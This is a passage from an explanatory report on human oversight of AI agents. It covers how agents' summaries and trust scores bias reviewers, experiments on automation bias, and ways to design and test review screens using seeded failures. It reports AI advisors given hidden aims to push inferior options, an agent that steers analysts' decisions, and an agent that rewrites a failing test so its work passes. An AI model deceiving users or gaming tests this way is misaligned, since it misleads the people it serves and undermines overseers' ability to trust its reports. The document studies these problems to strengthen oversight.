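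The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant, but with 50 people the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The analysts also had less freedom in choosing a recommendation. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, so an analyst's own estimate already pointed towards one recommendation.

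But that estimate depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations just from the options the agent had favoured on those four choices. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The agent may have had little left to influence at the end because it had already influenced so much of the analysis. If so, someone who carefully questioned only the final recommendation would have missed most of the agent's influence.

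Afterwards, the analysts could mostly recall what they had decided, and over half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. This needn't be dishonest, since someone justifying a statistical method will naturally talk about the method. But a manager reading the explanations wouldn't know that a coin flip had decided which option the agent argued for.

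The trial has important limits. The researchers told the agent to take a side, and an agent without such instructions might lean less strongly or present both options. The trial also measured influence rather than over-reliance. Neither option was wrong, so following the agent was not an error, and an analyst with no strong preference could reasonably have accepted its suggestion. The results also don't show which analysts found the agent's arguments convincing and which just went along with them. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Finally, the analysts were working with an agent rather than reviewing a finished run.

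The agent also seems to have been useful. IT之家 reports that 6% of the analyses done with it had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it, and that the typical analysis took 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. It also reports that more experience or expertise didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence. However, the trial had only 50 people, so it could detect only a large difference.

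*How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the trial as a question about human oversight. An experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that people would resist an agent if its preferred option were clearly worse. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 people discussed everyday financial or emotional decisions with an AI advisor. Two of the three advisors had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option.

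Those two advisors raised the odds of people preferring an inferior option roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial scenarios, 87% and 79% of people still called them helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral advisor. The participants were members of the public talking to a chatbot, so the result may not apply to specialists with data in front of them.

### Checking within the agent's framing

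A reviewer who begins with the agent's account tends to check what it contains. The account determines which question the reviewer asks, which options they compare and which evidence they look at. Even if they check competently and every statement they check is true, they can miss an error in something the account did not lead them to examine.

In the final test of the redesigned trace, 10 of the 12 people checked parts of the work that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether the screenshots matched the text, and could miss an error elsewhere. Programmers reran the example that came with the task, web users examined the product the agent had chosen, and analysts defended the measure it had proposed. The colleague who approved the session change could have missed a security flaw even after confirming that sessions now last 24 hours and that all the tests pass.

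Reviewers can miss errors when they only check what an agent's summary covers. Unlike the habit of approving prompts without reading them, this can also affect people who read carefully. More time won't necessarily help if they spend it confirming the summary, and a long list of successful checks may even make them more confident.

This is an interpretation, however, because none of these studies varied whether people saw the agent's account before or after deciding what to look for. Some of the missed errors have simpler explanations. The less experienced programmers may not have known enough to see the defect, and people in a laboratory may not have cared much.

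A randomised trial by Bono (2025) found much better results with Microsoft's agent for sorting emails that employees had reported as possible phishing. Security analysts who used the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute, and the accuracy of their verdicts improved by 77%. They spent 53% more time on malicious emails and did not tend to simply accept the agent's verdict that an email was malicious.

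Microsoft was testing its own product, but the result is plausible. Each verdict concerned a single email and had a right answer, and an analyst could check it by reading the email, which the agent hadn't produced. The task was therefore more like reading a mammogram than reviewing a long run. The finding that analysts didn't simply accept the agent's verdicts covers only the emails it called malicious. Any attack the agent missed would be among the emails it called harmless, which analysts have less reason to check.

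## Interface designs meant to keep reviewers checking

Reviewers who start from an agent's account of its work tend to check only what the account covers. One remedy is to hide the account, or the score, until they have looked at the work and formed a view. Other designs make each check quicker, let reviewers practise with automation that fails, or replace a plain green or red signal with one that shows degrees of uncertainty. Researchers have tested all of these, but mostly in tasks involving meals, mazes and simulated control rooms. Many of the designs made for overseeing AI agents are still proposals.

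### Deciding before the score appears

With this design, the colleague reviewing the session change would first see the request and the changed files, and would see the 92 only after recording whether to merge them. Deciding first should make the reviewer harder to anchor. Researchers call such a step a cognitive forcing function, because it interrupts a quick judgment and makes the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose.

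In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three forcing steps with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI found the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some versions, they saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing versions, they had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. Those who decided first could then revise their answer.

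| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing steps made people less likely to follow the AI's wrong suggestions, but on meals where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people without an AI. The steps also did not improve overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled out most of the gain from rejecting wrong suggestions. A forcing step therefore makes most sense where approving bad work does much more harm than questioning good work.

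The three steps had similar effects, so the experiment doesn't show that recording a judgment works better than a 30-second wait.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy demanding thinking with people who don't. Both groups got better at finding the ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only those who enjoy demanding thinking showed a clear improvement on the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement. Their success rate on these meals rose from 2% to 11%. The other group's rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could easily be due to chance. The people who gained most also liked the forcing steps less than the ordinary display and trusted the AI less when using them.

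When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses its review screen with a satisfaction survey could easily pick one that works less well in those cases.

Forcing steps don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. A reviewer who has to record a view on fifty agent runs a day may start typing "fine" out of habit. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" only when the stakes are high. That should make the habit form more slowly, though they offer it as a proposal.

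### Making a check cheaper

A reviewer may also skip a check because it takes too long. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier.

In one experiment, people had to say which of a maze's four exits was the real one, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and whenever its answer was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighted path reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes, which were tedious to solve by hand, but made no detectable difference on small and medium ones.

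The explanation's format mattered as much as its content. When the AI gave the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people followed wrong answers about as often as they did with no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Larger bonuses for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

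A maze path is an unusually good explanation, because anyone who follows it to the exit without hitting a wall knows the answer is right. An agent's summary is much weaker evidence of correctness. Software that can colour a path blue after it hits a wall has already detected the mistake, so a person hardly needs to check the path.

Quicker checks are most useful when software can locate what needs review but can't assess it. For example, software can easily detect that an agent edited a test after the test failed, but it can't so easily determine whether the edit was legitimate. A developer who sees the old and new versions side by side may know in seconds.

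Lower costs also make more checks worth doing. In the earlier example, a check on a green run cost $2 and prevented only $0.53 of losses on average. If a better display cut the cost to $0.20 and the check still found half of all failures, the check would save more than it cost on average.

### Practising with automation that fails

Telling people that a system can fail has much less effect than letting them see it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. A computer aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, half of them also saw it miss two of ten faults, while it worked perfectly for the rest.

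In the test that followed, the aid detected nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. The difference had almost disappeared by the next fault the aid missed, because the students who had only heard the warning had now experienced a failure too.

But the practice didn't help with a different kind of error. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of the students followed it, with little difference between the two groups. In an earlier study that Bahner and colleagues describe, students saw wrong diagnoses in training instead. They then checked diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't monitor the system more closely when no alarm was on.

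Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey later ran a similar experiment with 88 students (*Misuse of automation*, 2010). Some saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave another at the end, 4.5% of these students followed it, compared with 20.4% of those who had not seen it fail before. One early failure seems to have kept people careful for up to two hours, but only 11 students followed the final wrong diagnosis, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

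*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training can't prevent automation bias. These results fit that conclusion fairly well, since practice reduced particular errors without eliminating them. Practice for agent reviewers would have to include each important kind of failure, such as a rewritten test, a false claim in a summary and a bad assumption. A reviewer who has practised only on runs with missing warnings may still believe a false report.

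Practice doesn't guarantee attention either. Of the 11 students who followed the last wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the information they needed to see that it was wrong, but four of those five seemed not to have properly taken it in. Similarly, a log showing that a reviewer opened the test file would not prove that they understood it.

Some consultants want companies to continue this practice on the job. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports their advice to slip errors into AI output, share the results with the team without naming anyone, rotate reviews between teams, and appoint a weekly "AI skeptic". These ideas seem sensible, but the article reports no tests of them.

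### Alarms that show degrees of doubt

A likelihood alarm has several levels, each indicating how likely it is that something is wrong, whereas an ordinary alarm is only on or off. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) found that likelihood alarms could help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load, but the experiment had only four participants.

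In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) tested 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system checked 100 containers and raised an alert for 68 of them. They also had to decide whether to repair each container. The study compared three alarm systems that were equally good at telling faulty containers from sound ones but had different numbers of levels.

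| Alarm system | Alert | Chance of a real fault | Average number repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| On or off | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| With one warning level | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| With two warning levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

People with graded alarms made fewer unnecessary repairs, but they didn't miss significantly fewer faulty containers. With one warning level, the 52 yellow alerts included about 15 real faults, and people ignored about three quarters of those alerts.

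The experiment's scoring made it reasonable to ignore any alert that was less than 50% likely to be right, because a missed fault and an unnecessary repair each lost participants two points. A reviewer of AI agents usually has more to lose from a miss. If letting a harmful action through is 50 times as bad as stopping a safe one, even a yellow alert with an 18% chance of being right deserves attention. A graded alarm can therefore encourage people to ignore the cases they should open, unless it also shows how bad a mistake would be.

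The students in this experiment couldn't inspect the containers, whereas a reviewer can open the trace. In an earlier experiment with the same simulated plant, people made better decisions with either kind of alarm when they could look at the raw data. The extra checking slowed their other work with on-or-off alarms but not with graded ones.

Wiczorek and colleagues also told people how often each alert was right and let them practise with feedback. Reviewers of AI agents seldom get either. They can't know how often an amber badge is right unless someone has compared the runs marked amber with their outcomes.

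### Designs for reviewing agents

Many proposals for agents start by reducing the number of things people have to approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt didn't describe what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

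*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start, carry out low-risk actions without asking, ask before risky ones, and never take certain actions. It also proposes checkpoints that let people undo an agent's changes, so they don't have to catch every problem beforehand. These suggestions come from a study of developers' habits and still need testing.

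Some evidence suggests that developers would welcome this. In a survey of 21 experienced users in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred an agent to check in at important milestones, and another two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. But the forcing experiment showed that people's preferences are a poor guide here. Turan's simulation supports asking less often, though its result depends on an assumed fatigue curve.

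Approving larger pieces of work also gives the reviewer more to understand at once. An agent with permission to read customer records and send email might still do harm by combining the two. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links a request to earlier steps and shows their combined effect. In its experiment, some volunteers use this screen and others get the same facts as a log in time order. This is a good comparison because it separates the effect of organising information from the effect of adding more.

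Links to evidence in the web agent's redesigned trace didn't help people catch more wrong answers. Such links make the agent's claims easier to check, but they don't reveal problems the agent never mentions.

Listing a score's components worst first would at least stop a good average from hiding a bad result. A reviewer checking the agent that scored 92.4 overall would first see its 70 for permission compliance. The argument for this design is mainly arithmetic, and noisy components would regularly put false problems at the top of the list.

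In design workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI that had marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most started re-marking every answer, then found that they couldn't finish and that the AI was saving them no work.

The participants then designed better screens on paper, working in four groups. All four wanted to sort or group the answers, for instance to find students who had only just failed. One participant wanted to start with the answers the AI was least confident about. Two groups removed the accept and reject buttons for individual answers because these encouraged people to mark everything again, and kept only a button to finish the task.

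Nobody tested these designs, and some could backfire. If an AI gives wrong answers with high confidence, as GPT-5-mini did for many records of office agents, sorting by confidence puts its worst work last. Removing the accept button may stop people from redoing the AI's work, but it also removes the record of which cases they considered.

Many displays show only passes and failures, so a missing check can look like a good result, as missing monitoring data can in Collibra's formula. A grey "not checked" label would make these gaps visible. But Faas and colleagues warn that showing people how many cases they haven't checked may overwhelm them or make them think they have to check everything.

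If the agent writes the list of checks, it will miss the same problems as the agent's summary. A team could instead write a short list of checks for each risky kind of change before the work starts.

### The screen with the 92, redrawn

For the session change, these ideas might produce the following screen:

| Original screen | Redrawn screen | Support for the change |
|---|---|---|
| The score of 92 comes first | The colleague sees the request and changed files, and records a decision before any score appears | Tested on meals, where it reduced reliance on wrong advice (Buçinca and colleagues) |
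| "All tests pass" | "All tests pass, but the agent rewrote one after it failed", with both versions side by side | Tested on mazes, where easier checking reduced over-reliance (Vasconcelos and colleagues) |
| One overall score | Account security comes first and the 92 last | Proposed, because an average can hide a weak component |
| A summary without sources | Each statement links to the code or log entry behind it | Tested with a web agent, but people caught no more errors |
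| No mention of password changes | "Do password changes still end other sessions? Not checked" | Proposed, because people often miss defects that their checks don't cover |
| A green badge | An amber badge with the share of similar runs that later needed fixing | Tested in a simulated plant, where it reduced false alarms but not misses (Wiczorek and colleagues) |
| One click to approve, a written comment to object | A one-click "ask about this" next to each item | Tested in an annotation task, where people corrected fewer errors when it took more effort |

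The colleague would probably catch the problem on this screen, but it is easier to design a good screen for a bug you already know about. If the agent had broken something that wasn't on the list without touching a test, only the early decision and the amber badge might have made the colleague look harder.

The redrawn screen also takes longer to use, so a team might use it only for changes to logins, payments and customer data. Nobody has tested the whole combination, and its parts could interfere with each other. For example, a reviewer who has just written down "merge" may look for reasons to keep that answer when the amber badge appears.

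### Should people approve routine actions at all?

All of these designs are meant to improve how well people check. The alternative is to have an automated classifier do the routine checks while people set boundaries and handle exceptions.

There is a good case for using classifiers to catch dangerous commands. In Anthropic's approval study, the classifier stopped 89% of them and people stopped less than 14%. None of the designs above has closed a gap that large. A classifier doesn't get tired, and its maker can test it on thousands of cases and install an improvement everywhere at once. Training reviewers takes hours, and the training is lost when they leave.

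Checking an agent's work can also take a person longer than the agent took to do it. Patrick Hall, an AI specialist at George Washington University, gives American Banker the example of an agent that takes three minutes to prepare loan documents that a person then spends 11 hours verifying. That time might be better spent deciding what the agent may never do, making its actions reversible, and looking closely at the few cases the classifier can't settle. People seem to pay attention to decisions of this kind, since users of Anthropic's coding agent reject whole plans far more often than single prompts.

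Mitchell and colleagues want stronger human oversight, but even they recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't need human judgment. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) likewise favours screening that adapts to the risk of each action. The paper found only one published system with good results on both usefulness and preventing attacks, and none of the surveyed products had adopted it.

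The main reply is that someone still has to decide whether 89% is good enough, set the threshold, and notice if the classifier gets worse. They will often do this by reading its scores on a dashboard, which brings back complacency and misleading averages. One person's mistake now also affects every agent in the company. For example, a fall in the share of blocked actions would look the same on a chart whether the agents had become safer or the classifier had stopped recognising danger.

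Reading a small sample of allowed actions is also unlikely to catch rare harmful ones. If 1 in 9,500 is harmful, a reviewer who reads 300 at random has about a 3% chance of seeing at least one. Reviewers who handle exceptions see only the difficult cases, usually with the classifier's output attached, and lose practice with ordinary ones.

This reply is right about the classifier, but it doesn't improve routine human approval. People are at least better suited to judging a classifier than to approving a fiftieth prompt, because the task comes up less often, allows time to think, and can use cases with known answers. For frequent actions that are easy to undo, the evidence favours the classifier.

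The case for replacing human reviewers is much weaker for finished work. The agent that made the session change edited files and ran tests, and a classifier that looks for dangerous commands would probably have allowed every step. The harm came from how the new code behaved, and catching it required someone to ask what should happen when a customer changes their password.

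## How to test whether an oversight display leads to calibrated trust

Nobody knows whether the redrawn screen would lead reviewers to ask how a password change should affect open sessions. A team could find out by giving reviewers runs with known faults and counting how many they catch on each screen. Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment is a good model because it used known answers and changed only what people saw. A test of trust scores also needs a score that is sometimes wrong and review sessions long enough for attention to fade.

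### An experiment with six displays

Suppose a team collects 400 traces of finished runs. Experts have confirmed that the agent did something wrong in 40 of them and found nothing wrong in the other 360. The 40 are seeded failures, which are known bad cases placed among real ones to see whether reviewers catch them.

Each reviewer judges traces from this set on one of six displays. The display shows no score, a score alone, or a score with evidence, such as the old and new versions of any test the agent changed. Each of these comes in a plain and a polished design. The team assigns reviewers to displays at random, because otherwise more careful reviewers might choose the displays with more information and make them look more effective than they are.

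The seeded failures should be of several kinds, including silent ones like the rewritten test. Dissanayake and colleagues found that some of their planted defects were far easier to catch than others, so an evaluation that used only one kind would mostly measure how hard that kind is to spot.

The test can use the product's own scores, mistakes included, but the runs they get wrong may also be the hardest for people, as seems to have happened with Anthropic's classifier and testers. A reviewer who misses a failure that scored 92 might have missed it without the score. To isolate the score's effect, the team can show the same failure with a high score to half of the reviewers and with a low score to the rest. Any systematic difference in how often the two groups catch it is then due to the score. Made-up scores may fit some traces badly, so it makes sense to confirm the result with real ones.

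Made-up scores shouldn't be wrong too often either. Reviewers who notice that a score is wrong half the time will sensibly stop using it, and the test results will then hardly apply to a product that is usually right.

Experts should also recheck any "good" run that several reviewers flag. The experts may have missed faults in some of the 360, and it would be unfair to count a correct objection as a false alarm.

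### Long sessions and rare failures

A short test with plenty of failures will make almost any display look good. In the flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, complacency took more than ten minutes to appear. A study of airport X-ray screeners, described in the Swiss research centre CASRA's newsletter *Science Security* (2018), found that when screeners were busy, their hit rate began to fall after ten minutes and then fell faster as the shift went on. Reviewers in a test should also have other work to do, since complacency appears mainly when tasks compete for attention.

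Failures in the test have to be rare because people miss more of what they seldom see. A rate of 40 in 400 is already far higher than most reviewers see at work. But the test needs a certain number of failures to show anything, so making them rarer means making the test larger.

Suppose the team wants to be able to detect a fall from 70% of failures caught to 50%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, it needs about 93 independent judgments of seeded failures for each display. With only 40, it would detect such a fall less than half the time. If each run takes three minutes to review, the cost for one display is as follows:

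| Share of runs that are seeded failures | Runs to review | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 930 | 47 hours |
| 2% | 4,650 | 233 hours |
| 1% | 9,300 | 465 hours |

The figure of 93 judgments assumes that they are independent. A reviewer who catches one failure is more likely than average to catch the next, so ten judgments from one reviewer provide less information than one judgment from each of ten reviewers. If each reviewer judges ten seeded failures and the correlation between judgments by the same reviewer is 0.1, the team needs about 177 judgments.

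One way around this is to recruit 93 people for each display and give each person a single seeded failure among 50 runs, which takes two and a half hours per person. Anthropic's approval study did roughly this, giving each tester one dangerous command. The team could also randomly place the failure early for some people and late for others, to see whether people become less careful over time. But comparing early and late failures within each display would need more people, because each group would include only half of that display's participants.

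A proposal published in May 2026 describes an experiment in which 200 people would check an AI's work in a simulated phishing-detection task. The experiment would vary how long the AI is right before it fails. The hypothesis is that longer streaks make people worse at spotting the failure. The proposal is only a design so far, but the experiment would bear directly on trust scores, because a reviewer of a good agent may see hundreds of correct runs in a row.

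### Sensitivity and leniency in a worked example

Suppose that one group of reviewers judges the 400 runs without a score and another judges them with one. The results (invented here) are:

| | No score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded failures caught | 28 of 40 (70%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Good runs wrongly flagged | 36 of 360 (10%) | 18 of 360 (5%) |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.81 | 1.64 |
| Response criterion (*c*) | 0.38 | 0.82 |

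The reviewers with a score missed eight more failures, which looks as if the score made them worse at the job. But they also raised half as many false alarms. The standard formulas for sensitivity and the response criterion take both into account:

*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.524 and 10% becomes −1.282. Without the score, *d′* is therefore 0.524 + 1.282, or 1.81, and *c* is −½ × (0.524 − 1.282), or 0.38. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a higher *c* means more leniency.

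In this example, the reviewers missed more failures mainly because they became more lenient. If their sensitivity had stayed at 1.81 and only their criterion had moved, they would have caught about 21 failures. Leniency therefore accounts for roughly seven of the eight extra misses, and reduced sensitivity for about one.

The sample also gives better evidence about leniency than about ability. If every judgment is independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in *c* runs from 0.13 to 0.76, so the reviewers almost certainly became more lenient. The interval for the change in *d′* runs from −0.79 to 0.47, so the score could have made them considerably worse at telling runs apart, or somewhat better.

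If a score has made reviewers too lenient, the team might move the cut-off for a green badge or tell reviewers how often green runs fail. If the score has made them less able to see faults, the team probably needs a different display.

Greater leniency isn't necessarily bad. The score led to 8 more misses and 18 fewer false alarms, so on this set of runs it does net harm only if a miss costs more than 2.25 times as much as a false alarm. Failures are much rarer at work. If 1 run in 1,000 is bad and reviewers behave as they did in the test, the score does net harm only if a miss costs more than about 250 times as much as a false alarm. For a failure that costs $10,000, that means a false alarm would have to cost less than about $40. This is a rough estimate, because reviewers would probably miss a larger share of failures if failures were rarer.

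The formulas fail if a reviewer catches every seeded failure or none, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. This happens often when each reviewer sees few seeded failures. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count of flagged runs and 1 to each total before calculating the percentages.

### When the score is right and when it is wrong

The totals leave out which failures people missed. Suppose that the score was low for 24 of the 40 seeded failures and high for the other 16. The runs in the example might then divide like this:

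| Runs | Score | Flagged without a score | Flagged with a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 failures | Low (right) | 17 | 18 |
| 16 failures | High (wrong) | 11 | 2 |
| 36 good runs | Low (wrong) | 4 | 14 |
| 324 good runs | High (right) | 32 | 4 |

(The first group never saw a score, but the team can still sort its decisions by the score each run would have had.)

With the score, these reviewers became much more lenient towards runs with high scores and somewhat stricter towards runs with low ones. They approved 14 of the 16 failures that wrongly received high scores, compared with 5 without a score. This is over-reliance, and so are the 10 extra false alarms on good runs with low scores. Under-reliance was much less of a problem. The reviewers approved 6 of the 24 failures that rightly received low scores, and flagged only 4 good runs that rightly received high ones.

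An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why responses to right and wrong advice need to be measured separately. Adding explanations to an AI's advice raised people's "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points with one way of presenting the advice and by 3.8 points with another. However, the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice, and people corrected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without. People seem to have followed the AI a little more often rather than become better at recognising good advice. That raises average appropriate reliance whenever the AI is usually right.

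The display's evidence can be wrong even when its score is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, points out that an AI's prediction can be correct while its explanation is incorrect, or the reverse. The seeded cases should therefore include some failures with a low score and a misleading summary, to test whether the summary leads reviewers to disbelieve the score.

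### Judging before and after the advice

Even a split by whether the score was right doesn't show what a person would have decided alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have each person make a decision, see the AI's advice and then decide again. They calculate two percentages:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
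- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. Both percentages are high only for people who can tell when to follow the AI.

Schemmer and colleagues tried this with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half of them also saw which words had most influenced the AI. This raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = .05), while RSR barely changed (71.9% without the highlighted words, 69.5% with them). People who saw the highlighted words followed more good advice without a clear increase in their errors from bad advice. But their final accuracy was only 56.3%, not significantly better than that of their first answers. The researchers had picked the reviews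 so that the AI was right exactly half the time, which makes the two percentages easier to measure but is unrealistic for a commercial product.

The two-step method has a serious problem as a test of oversight displays, because making people decide first can itself reduce over-reliance, as in the experiment with pictures of meals by Buçinca and colleagues. It also means that a "score first" screen no longer shows the score first. A team could instead run the two-step version with a separate group and measure only hits and false alarms in the other groups.

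RAIR and RSR also leave out every case where the person and the AI agree at first, which may include the approval of the session change. If the colleague was already inclined to approve, the score of 92 didn't change the colleague's mind, but it may have stopped the colleague from reading on. Measures of changed answers miss this kind of harm, but comparing separate groups with and without a score can detect it, because the comparison counts every missed failure regardless of what the reviewer thought at first.

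No measure has become standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* finds limited research on whether the main measures are valid across fields, so a team should report the raw counts along with any percentages.

### How well reviewers could have done

To decide whether reviewers rely on a score too much, a team also needs to know how well the reviewers could have done with the information they had. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares each person with an ideal decision-maker. This decision-maker sees the same case, the person's judgment and the AI's recommendation, and always follows either the judgment or the recommendation, whichever is more likely to lead to a good result.

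The reliance level can be defined as the share of disagreements between a person and an AI in which the person goes with the AI. Suppose a reviewer and a score disagree about 100 runs. Sixty are routine changes, and the score is right about 54 of them. The other 40 involve account security, and the score is right about only 8. The reviewer is right whenever the score is wrong.

| How the reviewer decides | Follows the score on | Right decisions |
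|---|---|---|
| Always follows the score | 100 runs | 62 |
| Follows it on routine runs only (the ideal) | 60 runs | 86 |
| Follows it on all routine runs and half of the security runs | 80 runs | 74 |
| Follows it on 60% of each kind | 60 runs | About 52 |

The score is right more often than the reviewer, so a reviewer who can't tell the two kinds of run apart should always follow the score, which gives a baseline of 62 right decisions. The ideal is 86, so good judgment could add at most 24.

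In the third row, the reviewer relies on the score too much and loses 12 right decisions. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss and divide it by the 24 available, which gives 0.5. In the last row, the reviewer follows the score exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker but on the wrong runs. The reviewer loses about 34 right decisions this way, which is called discrimination loss, and does worse than someone who always follows the score.

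The last reviewer would seem perfectly calibrated to someone who looked only at how often people followed the score. Experiments have produced a milder version of this problem. Bansal and colleagues attributed the lack of improvement in their study of explanations partly to over-reliance. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the study's law school questions and found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this hurt their results very little. Most of their loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept. If that is also true of agent reviewers, telling them to trust a score less would hardly help, and it would be better to show them which kinds of run the score gets wrong.

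The framework can also show that an experiment could not have answered its question. In a study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from their judgments. Before starting an experiment, a team should check that its reviewers can add something to the score on the chosen runs, because otherwise no display will make their judgments useful.

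The ideal is hard to work out because two traces are rarely alike, so nobody can observe how often the score is right for each exact trace. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit, which treats the data as the whole truth, and a lower limit, which groups similar cases together. A team with only 40 seeded failures will probably get limits that are far apart.

The method also lets the team weight mistakes differently, so that a missed security hole counts for more than an unnecessary question to a colleague.

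Their reanalysis of a third experiment suggests a small improvement to the test. People predicting whether defendants would be arrested again did better when they gave a probability than when they answered yes or no. Reviewers could likewise give the probability that each run is sound before they approve or reject it. The team could then draw a reliability diagram for the reviewers as well as for the score, which would measure calibrated trust about as directly as possible.

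### Trust ratings, approval rates and time on page

Companies usually have easier measures available, such as asking reviewers whether they trust the dashboard, counting approvals, or timing how long each page stays open. These are useful supporting evidence but misleading on their own.

Stated trust is only loosely related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI did follow its recommendations more often, but the correlation was moderate (*r* = .425) and explained about 18% of the variation between people. Schemmer and colleagues' experiment tested the effect of highlighting words. Trust was almost identical in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, although one group followed considerably more good advice. A survey of trust alone would not have detected this difference.

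Questionnaires about complacency have a similar weakness. Merritt and colleagues wrote a new one and tested it on 475 people. The part about attitudes to monitoring predicted how often people said they would check a machine in imaginary situations (*r* = −.42). The researchers didn't measure how often people actually checked one, and they recommend eye tracking for that.

Approval rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many runs deserved approval. In the worked example, reviewers approved 84% of runs when they saw no score and 90.5% when they saw one. A reviewer who caught 38 of the 40 failures and raised no false alarms would also approve 90.5% of runs.

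In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a case from Spain. An outside audit found that police officers followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The EDPS accepts that this may reflect trust in the tool but says it also raises questions about whether the officers were using their own judgment. The 95% figure is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to answer those questions.

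Time on page is ambiguous too. Reviewers may leave a page quickly because they rightly used the score to focus elsewhere, or they may spend a long visit confirming the agent's summary. It would be more informative to record whether reviewers opened the file containing the fault before they decided, and compare this with whether they caught the fault.

### Seeded threats at airports

Airports have used seeded failures in everyday work for many years. Their system, called threat image projection (TIP), inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the screener looks at the bag again without the false threat. Airports use TIP to measure screeners' performance and to keep them alert by making threats seem less rare.

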